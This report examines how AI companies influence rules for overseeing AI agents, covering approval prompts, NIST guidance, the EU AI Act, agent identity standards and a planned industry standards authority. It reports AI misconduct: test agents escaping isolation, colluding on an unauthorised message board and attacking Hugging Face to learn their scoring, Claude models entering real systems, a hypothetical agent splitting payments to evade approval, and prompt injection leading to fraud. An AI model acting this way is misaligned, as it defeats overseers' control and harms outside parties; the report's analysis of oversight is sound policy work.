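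OpenAI was much stricter about ChatGPT's agent mode, which it trained to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. The agent would therefore have declined to pay the shop's invoices by bank transfer, even if the owner wanted it to. The two products suggest that OpenAI had no single position on approval in 2025 and set the level of approval according to what the agent could damage. But ChatGPT's refusals and requests for permission depended on the model's training, not on outside limits.

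Besides the rejection rates, Anthropic has published other evidence for its change. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report, gives further results from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. The automated check alone stopped 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Adding human approval would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers stopped just six commands that the check missed.

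The same report compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Severe" means at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. The evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but it isn't a fair comparison because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval. Anthropic also used a model to grade the severity.

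### What each company has to sell

Most of these positions suit the business of the company that holds them. Anthropic sells models and agents, which customers can use for longer if they don't have to approve each step. Amazon sells AgentCore, which supplies most of the parts of Amazon's "security box". In a separate post, AWS contrasts an agent on a laptop, which inherits all the user's permissions, with an agent on AWS, which runs inside set limits. Microsoft wants every agent to have an identity and an owner, and it sells Agent 365 and Copilot Studio, which it presents as ways to manage agents' risks.

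NVIDIA's commercial interest is equally clear. OpenShell is free and developers can extend it to Arm and Intel hardware, but Sentry runs on NVIDIA's own chip. Campus Technology's *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (2026) describes the company's agent software as part of its effort to sell more than chips and servers. NVIDIA also releases open models, whose weights anyone can download. This gives it another reason to argue, as it does in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, that safety depends on the controls around a model and not just on whether the model is open or closed.

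Perplexity and Salesforce both sell agents, so each benefits from guidance that reassures customers without slowing the product much. Cognition has a similar interest in isolation, because customers who trust the virtual machine can let the coding agent work alone for longer. Google sells agents, models and cloud services, and would benefit from common benchmarks if its models scored well on them.

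Self-interest explains less than it first appears to, because it could explain almost any position. If Anthropic had asked for more approvals, a critic could say that it wanted to burden smaller rivals. Beliefs can also shape products, since a company that believes in isolation will probably build isolation software. And some of the companies' statements do little for sales. Anthropic admits that models can't secure themselves, and Amazon wants people to decide on every financial transaction, which makes agents less convenient. Anthropic also stopped charging individuals and teams for the extra computation that auto mode uses, although it may recover the money if people use Claude Code more.

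The case for enforcement outside the model doesn't depend on the companies that sell it. Wallsten and Lam report that two policy research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Foundation for American Innovation, cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Commercial interest better explains which outside control a company recommends than why it recommends one at all. Amazon recommends a cloud service, NVIDIA a chip and Microsoft an identity system.

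### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The disagreement became public in a much broader form on November 25, 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills relied on unnamed people for the internal views but also quoted public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

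Rival executives had already taken the opposing position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people should have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete a task such as driving a car or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that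 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet's article "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

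Amodei's distinction makes most of the record consistent. Someone can want AI to drive cars because it crashes less and still want elected governments to write the traffic laws. But some decisions fall on both sides of the distinction. A system that decides which patients get the last intensive-care beds completes a specific task and also exercises power over people who never agreed to it. Mills also cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. Amodei offered this only as one possible future, but distributing resources that way is much closer to governing than to driving a car.

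The charge against rivals is partly right. By late 2025, Codex ran many commands without asking, so OpenAI's talk of human control did not mean that a person approved each step. But OpenAI did act differently in ChatGPT's agent mode, which refused bank transfers and required users to watch some tasks. The charge also partly applies to Anthropic, since all these companies are automating longer and longer tasks.

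### Where the companies differ

The executives largely agree that AI should not govern society. Castro reports that Altman called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. Amodei and Microsoft also favour limits on AI that builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision. None of the executives in the November dispute proposed a different approval rule for agents.

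The companies also largely agree that people can't usefully approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity told NIST this, and Meta's rule requires supervision only for a risky combination of abilities. Phrases such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful oversight" are therefore a poor guide to how strict a company is.

The companies disagree about binding rules. Microsoft wants mandatory testing of the most advanced models, Anthropic said in its filing that it preferred measurement to mandates for agent security, and Meta rejected even a voluntary European code. Microsoft's public position on outside scrutiny is therefore the strictest of the three, although Anthropic already lets government testers examine its models voluntarily. The sharpest conflict over forbidden uses has been between Anthropic and the Pentagon, not between AI companies.

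They also disagree about what should replace the missing approvals. NVIDIA and Amazon rely mostly on fixed limits that the agent can't influence, while Anthropic's default for Claude Code relies more on an AI model's judgment. The gap may narrow, because Amazon expects that specialised AI agents could eventually do some of what fixed rules do now, and Anthropic recommends sandboxes as well.

Companies that agree a person should approve "consequential" actions disagree about which actions count. Suppose the shop's agent wants to pay a $40 invoice. Under Amazon's principles, the agent would ask the owner first, because the payment is a financial transaction. Under Perplexity's proposal, it would pay without asking if the estimated risk were below the owner's threshold. Under Anthropic's approach, whether it asked would depend on whether the product treated a small bank transfer as hard to undo.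 ChatGPT's 2025 agent mode would have refused to make the transfer.

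## How company positions enter technical standards

Companies that want to shape American guidance on AI agents mostly present their views to NIST. NIST staff write the guidance, anyone may comment, and companies are generally not required to follow it. In Europe, standards bodies work under a law that already requires human oversight. Shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol can spread without a decision by any public authority.

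### From NIST's questions to its guidance

On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests AI companies' models, issued a request for information. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* invited developers, deployers and security researchers, among others, to comment through a public website until 9 March, and promised only voluntary guidelines. Because NIST asked questions instead of offering a draft, nobody can trace a company's influence by comparing the text before and after the comments.

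On 17 February, three weeks before comments closed, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines of work: supporting "industry-led" standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The March filings arrived after NIST had decided to let industry lead, so they can't have caused that decision.

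Companies could also reach NIST in person. It planned to hold listening sessions starting in April, and in May it held a workshop on AI incidents. Speakers at the workshop included the head of Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, according to NIST (2026).

The commenters listed by Wallsten and Lam range from OpenAI and JPMorgan Chase to Lockheed Martin, California's privacy regulator and researchers at Princeton. NIST staff summarised the replies in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that basic security practices still apply but need adapting. They suggested that government offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

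NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) followed in October, with ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) reports that President Trump had renamed the technology by executive order. CAISI now has a matching name.

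The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". They said the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The intended audience includes the company that trained the model behind the shop's agent, but probably not the shop owner.

The trade press treated the practices as a plan for "rogue" agents, as in Townsend's (2026) *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. In an opinion piece that appears to discuss the same document, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that NIST's playbook leaves victims exposed. The agencies' ten practices do include coordinating with affected parties, and another part of the document advises organisations to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But both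 are voluntary, so victims can't insist on either, and the complaint has some force.

Six national cyber agencies had already published joint guidance on agents in May 2026. Like NIST's guidance, it doesn't bind companies, but a court, buyer or insurer could use it as a written measure of reasonable care. Cyber agencies can issue such guidance without a public docket like NIST's, so it's harder to tell whether a company influenced the text.

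### Approval scaled to the stakes

Several companies told NIST that a person should approve an agent's action when the stakes are high. Wallsten and Lam attribute this position to ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta. They describe Docusign's worry as a "$1M renewal without a checkpoint", in which an agent renews a large contract without anyone reviewing it first. Anthropic (2026) was more tentative, saying that a pause "may be worth the friction" for actions such as deleting a live database or writing to a large mailing list.

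None of the ten technical controls in the October guidance is about approval, and none includes a checkpoint where a person approves a costly or irreversible action before the agent takes it. The agencies advise organisations to limit an agent's access, give it instructions that "clearly identify the task scope", and build ways to stop it quickly. They appear to have left the proposal out.

Their definition of an incident does include an agent getting around measures the operator imposed to ensure human oversight. Suppose the shop owner requires approval for payments above $500, and the agent splits a $900 payment in two to avoid asking. The agent has gotten around an oversight measure. If the owner had never set a threshold, there would be no measure to get around. The definition therefore covers evasion of any approval rule an operator chooses, but the technical controls don't include a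 recommendation to have one.

The document's scope probably explains the lack of a human approval rule better than lobbying does. An agent under test in a closed environment may take thousands of actions overnight, and most of them can't hurt anyone outside, so asking a person to approve them would make little sense. The trade associations' request for non-prescriptive guidance may also have discouraged an approval rule, but the omission alone doesn't prove it. NIST could still recommend human approval in guidance for ordinary customers.

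### Limits outside the model

The proposal for enforcement outside the model did much better. Perplexity had asked for at least one layer of control that doesn't depend on a language model's reasoning. According to Wallsten and Lam, the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike asked for the same thing, as did the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI developers cooperate on safety. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Forum added that agents are still hard to test for security weaknesses. This is a good reason not to rely on tests of the model alone.

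The trade association CCIA (2026) wanted "both deterministic measures and reasoning-based" defences. A deterministic control produces the same result every time. For example, if the shop's payment software rejects any account not already on file, it will reject the account on a forged invoice no matter how convincing the email is.

Some in the industry saw limits to this approach. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BSA, which represents software companies, told NIST that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control with "rule-based security controls". BSA also thought that fixed policies work poorly when an agent keeps switching between tools. Both points seem right, since nobody can write a rule in advance for every harmful combination of harmless steps. But they are reasons to add other defences to fixed rules, not to drop the rules.

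In October, the agencies recommended most of what Perplexity had asked for. They advised organisations to limit agents' network access through "a strict allowlist where possible", which blocks every destination not on the list, and to route any access an agent does need through "a monitored gateway". They also recommended "infrastructure for automated enforcement" of a written control policy.

The agencies still weakened the proposal in two ways. The phrase "where possible" lets an organisation decide that a strict list is impractical. Automated enforcement also doesn't have to be deterministic, so an organisation could follow the advice by using a second AI model to watch the agent and block suspicious actions, and an attacker might fool that model too.

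This outcome is hard to credit to the companies. The agencies linked their advice on network access to existing entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide for all kinds of organisations. A NIST engineer could have chosen much the same controls without reading the docket. By then, agents had also broken out of test environments at several AI companies, so containment would have been an obvious priority even if every company had asked for something else.

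### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that its definition of a security incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The definition comes from federal law and depends largely on whether something threatens a system or its information "without lawful authority". Anthropic objected that an agent can have permission for everything it does and still do damage. It wrote that existing frameworks have "no category for a failure where nothing malfunctioned".

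Seven months later, the agencies defined a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. The limits must serve to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

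The table applies this definition to four cases. The first three come from Anthropic's filing.

| What the agent does | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| It has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation | Probably, because it gets around a limit on how it may communicate |
| It is barred from the personnel system, so it works out salaries from files it may read | Only if the bar implies that it shouldn't learn salaries at all |
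| It is told to delete last month's emails and one person's emails, and deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap | Probably not, because the user ordered a deletion and the agent misread the order |
| It obeys hidden text in an email and pays a fraudster | No, because the agencies count an attacker's instruction as an instruction |

The agencies therefore adopted much of the idea but narrowed it. The definition still excludes cases where an agent misunderstands a request but breaks no limit, although this is perhaps the kind of failure the shop owner is most likely to see. The word "significant" also excludes small losses. But the agencies added a second category that Anthropic hadn't requested, the "near-miss", for events that could foreseeably have become control incidents.

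The best evidence that Anthropic and Microsoft caused this change, rather than NIST simply agreeing with them, would be a published reply in which NIST accepts one of their comments. It would also help to show that NIST used wording that first appeared in one of their filings, or changed direction soon after reading one.

There are some signs of a change of direction. Anthropic pointed out that a 2024 draft of NIST's risk profile for generative AI had named misaligned goals as a risk, and that NIST dropped the passage from the final version. At the May workshop, two NIST researchers presented a proposed category of "AI-induced incidents". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) defined it to include both malfunctions and deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon. By October, the agencies had a separate category for actions that nobody had directed,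 which is closer to the distinction in Anthropic's filing. Cihon, one of the two presenters, had helped write NIST's summary of the comments and so knew the filings well.

But NIST had the basic idea before any company filed. In its January announcement, it mentioned models that cause harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Raunak and Cihon traced their work to the AI Action Plan, in which the government told NIST to help bring AI into incident response. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 white paper that already separated unintentional AI failures from attacks (In-Q-Tel, 2026). Outside the big AI companies, the Foundation for American Innovation also supported the idea, asking NIST to consider agents that depart from their authorised purpose even though their credentials are valid.

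The companies probably helped clarify a category that NIST would have created anyway. The breakouts between May and October may have done more than any filing to lead the agencies to separate malfunction from misuse, because they were real cases in which no attacker was directing the agents.

### Europe's law comes before its standards

The European Union's AI Act settled the requirements for human oversight that NIST left open. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting where people use it. Docusign and others proposed to NIST in 2026 that oversight should increase with the stakes, a principle that had been part of European law since 2024.

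Article 14 doesn't generally require per-action approval. A recruiter who uses an agent to screen job applicants must be able to reject its ranking, but doesn't have to approve each step the agent takes in reading a CV. The Act comes closest to per-action approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for uses such as law enforcement.

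The EU AI Act leaves out details that an engineer needs, such as how quickly a stop button must work or how much of an agent's record a reviewer must be able to see. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems, including one on human oversight. National standards bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, and many of those experts work for companies. Outsiders can comment on a draft through their national body before the national bodies vote on it.

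The draft on oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Companies won't have to follow the standard even when it is final. But once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies that don't follow it have to show compliance another way, which is usually slower and riskier.

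A developer that wants no approval rule therefore gains less in Europe than in the United States when a standard doesn't mention approval. If CEN and CENELEC leave it out, Article 14 still applies and the developer loses a clear way to comply. The developer would do better to argue for a lenient reading of effective oversight. The kind of monitoring that Anthropic prefers would satisfy the standard if the drafters accepted a readable log and a stop button. If they required a person to confirm every rejected applicant, the standard would be closer to Amazon's advice to keep people in charge of important decisions.

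Delay can also help companies that want looser rules. The drafters missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards, and when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, it gave the missing standards as a main reason. Companies had some reason to complain, since it is hard to build a product to a standard that doesn't exist. But the postponement to December 2027 also shows that slow drafting can delay a strict rule even if no drafter argues for a looser one.

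International standards could supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers how people can control automated AI systems, including how control passes between a person and a machine. The same committee produced ISO/IEC 42001 and has been working on ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight. These documents don't bind anyone until a law or contract refers to them. The committee's Japanese member also commented on NIST's docket, so the routes share some participants.

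### How a shared protocol becomes a standard

Anthropic would rather have industry foundations than traditional bodies write standards for agents. It told NIST that groups such as the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the Model Context Protocol, can avoid the "overhead and timelines" of a formal process. It also argued that such groups help keep standards "under American stewardship", because influence is "harder to coordinate" in international bodies. Anthropic's case for speed is strong. Its main rivals adopted the protocol within thirteen months, while Europe still had no final standard on oversight two and a half years after the Commission's request.

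The protocol spread because it became more useful as more companies adopted it. If a bank builds one connection that follows the protocol, customers can use it from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each new AI application that supports the protocol gives the bank more reason to build the connection, and each new connection makes it harder for an AI company to use a different method. Nobody requires the company to stay with the protocol, but eventually leaving it means losing access to thousands of tools.

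In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked organisations what support they were seeing for protocols such as Anthropic's. Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* (2026) lists the protocol as one of six standards that the NIST paper identifies as important, alongside much older methods for logging in and granting access. Anthropic had released the protocol in 2024, and fifteen months later it had become a starting point for official work, which got the company further than it could have by asking NIST to write such a tool.

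This route works much better for technical formats than for oversight. If two products format tool requests differently, the connection fails and somebody has to fix it, but the connection still works if they differ on whether to ask the user first. The protocol's market success therefore puts little pressure on companies to follow its advice that a person should be able to refuse a tool's use. That probably helps explain why the advice stayed in the protocol after a change of owner, even as Anthropic's own product moved away from approval prompts.

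The protocol can still make stricter oversight easier. As Anthropic explained to NIST, a tool's description can mark an action as destructive or irreversible, and an application could use that to decide when to ask the user. But whoever provides the tool also writes the description, so a malicious provider could label a deletion as harmless. Anthropic also admitted that support for narrower permissions is uneven. For example, not every connection lets the owner restrict an invoice-paying agent to known suppliers.

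### Who gains from the winning design

A technical standard can also give one company a financial advantage over its rivals. Wallsten and Lam think this danger is clearest in agent identity, the credentials that let a bank, for example, check that a payment request comes from a shop's agent and that the shop's owner has authorised it. Without a shared method, the bank may have to treat the agent as the owner, and it can't block the agent without also locking out the owner.

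The competing designs would favour different companies. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed tying an agent's name to a domain. Okta, which sells software that manages employees' logins, wants agents treated the same way, as "first-class digital identities". According to Forkast, Okta made a product for this generally available on 30 April 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published its own design that month, in which each agent gets a short-lived identity tied to claims that others can verify. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include technology companies, banks and security vendors, also gave NIST its views on identity.

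Wallsten and Lam's worry depends on NIST choosing one of these designs and on courts, buyers and insurers then adopting it. The company behind the chosen design would already have a working product to sell while its rivals rebuilt theirs. If that company also controlled later changes to the design, its lead could last for years.

They reply that the market is too fragmented for one company to dictate the choice. Fragmentation makes it harder for any particular company to get its design adopted, but it doesn't reduce the benefit to whichever company succeeds. It may even increase that benefit, because more rivals would have to adapt. Wallsten and Lam recognise this, and they see the risk in the standards process rather than in the present market.

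NIST hasn't chosen a design so far. By mid-2026, according to Forkast, nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity. Pillsbury thinks NIST's February consultation may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST continued the work with a series of blog posts, beginning with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026). By late October, it had moved on to general principles. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers these principles.

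NIST shares a phrase with Okta, but this is weak evidence that Okta persuaded anyone. When NIST wrote that organisations should treat agents as "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers", it described businesses and identity vendors as already agreed on this. It added that existing methods of delegating access can handle many uses of agents. If NIST keeps building on open standards that any company can use for free, the company whose position wins will probably gain a head start rather than control of the market.

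Anthropic warned NIST that if agents identify themselves when they visit websites, the companies that carry web traffic could use the identification to block agents or charge them by default. Developers would then have a reason to hide what their agents are, which would make the agents harder to hold to account. Anthropic sells agents that browse the web, so it benefits if they aren't blocked or charged. But the incentive to hide would exist regardless of Anthropic's interest, and it could arise even if NIST never chose a design for identifying agents.

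Large companies may threaten small developers more as a group than individually. According to Wallsten and Lam, ACT, a trade association for app developers, was the only commenter to directly raise the effect on competition. It warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could lock out small ones. The October practices show how this might happen, since they include single-use computing infrastructure, regular drills, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. A leading AI company can afford all of these, but a five-person firm that builds invoice agents probably can't.

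The burden is small for now because the agencies addressed organisations working with the most capable agents. It would grow if a city government copied the whole list into its contracts for ordinary office software. The five-person firm would then lose the business to a larger competitor, even though no single company wrote the standard.

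## The plan for a standards authority run by AI companies

AI companies can comment on NIST's guidance, but NIST's staff write it. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a working name), whose rules they would largely write themselves. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The companies borrowed the idea from Wall Street, where a private organisation polices brokers under a government agency's supervision. By September they planned to start without such an agency.

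### How brokers police themselves

A *self-regulatory organisation* is a body that an industry funds and largely runs to set rules for its members, with or without government supervision. The AI companies had in mind the American example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses securities professionals, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes.

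FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most of FINRA's new rules and can change the existing ones. If a brokerage lets an untrained employee sell risky bonds to pensioners, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. FINRA's record fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. Firms can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

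A private body can't get FINRA's power just by copying its rulebook. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court found that a private body probably can't use that kind of government power without supervision. An AI authority with no government agency overseeing it would have only the powers its members gave it by contract.

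### From Google's proposal to the Authority

Google's president of global affairs announced the company's proposal on 25 June (Walker, 2026). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member. Until experts agreed on a test of what models can do, a "frontier" model could be one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations.

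Each member would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that the company followed it. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to problems before the report became final, and only FARO would receive the report. Google had good reasons for some of this, since a public report could reveal security flaws. But until FARO adopted its own benchmarks, a company could pass the audit by following an undemanding framework it had written itself.

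Tech Policy Press objected that Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The objection seems fair. Google's standard for frontier models covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would leave most everyday uses to existing law. FARO would probably never deal with a shop's agent that paid a forged invoice, for example.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposed that a standards body choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model. Companies would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found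 major risks. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body working "before year-end".

Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the plan thoughtful, and that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount that within three days, Bloomberg had reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model.

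The three companies still disagreed about the government's role. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI wanted NIST's testing centre, CAISI, to be the government's main evaluator and federal law to override state laws, according to its June blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses. None of the three had asked for a body without government oversight.

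### The summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An investigation METR published in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

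Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered companies' systems during tests.

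These agents were in tests, so the incidents are weak evidence on whether a shop owner should approve each payment. They do show the value of outside scrutiny and of enforcement outside the model, and how much the public depends on companies to report their own failures. UK government testers reported one further case involving Claude, but the companies disclosed or confirmed most of the others. A common reporting rule could set what companies must disclose and how soon.

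Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight.

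*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, is the fullest account of that report and is in Chinese. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

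These plans cover outside scrutiny in some detail but don't mention approval of individual actions or default settings. Even a strict Authority could therefore leave each company free to decide when its agents ask for permission.

The founders hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It doesn't appear to have launched by early December. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

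### Who is in, who is out and why

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the only known founders. Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum with them but isn't among the three, though its president, Brad Smith, separately called for standards in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first round of evaluations, but the Authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

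Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected to the warnings about AI that prompted the proposal. The Straits Times (2026), in a report on the three companies' plan, quotes him calling such predictions "irresponsible" and saying that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Both men have commercial reasons to resist new limits, since Meta competes with the companies founding the body and Nvidia sells the chips that all of them use, but that doesn't make their objections wrong.

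According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang spoke against it. Stan adds that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did more. Meta may therefore face a private body controlled by its rivals, with no government agency to appeal to.

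Smaller companies worry that the Authority's standards will become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Open models make the problem harder because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run the model and the developer can't recall it. A rule that requires the developer to monitor every user would in effect forbid open release.

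A strict rule isn't anticompetitive just because some companies can't meet it. A model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous whoever publishes it. But Gomez would have less reason to worry if outsiders could vote on the standards and small developers could get their models tested cheaply. The founders had not decided how membership would work.

Zuckerberg and Huang did accept a weaker arrangement, a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four points built around internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree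 to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Enforcement was unclear, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

The accord covers more of the industry than the Authority's three founders do, probably because it requires less of its signatories. Each company can promise an audit without letting its rivals choose the auditor or set the pass mark.

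### Who tests, and what they measure

The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that the heads of all three companies wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release but had not agreed on who should do it. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted more tests to supplement its work. The group was still debating whether the Authority should run any tests itself.

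Money partly explains the dispute. Hassabis argued that most funding would have to come from industry, because good testing needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. A government tester is more independent of the companies but may have too few specialists and too little computing power. An industry tester could afford more tests, but its budget would depend on the companies whose releases it might delay. One compromise would be to make the companies pay a compulsory fee and have a public agency control the money.

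What the tests measure matters as much as who runs them. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

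To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) For *N* words,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

If the model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

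Perplexity is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate and works on any text. It also tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, so it gives more warning than an exam that a model either passes or fails.

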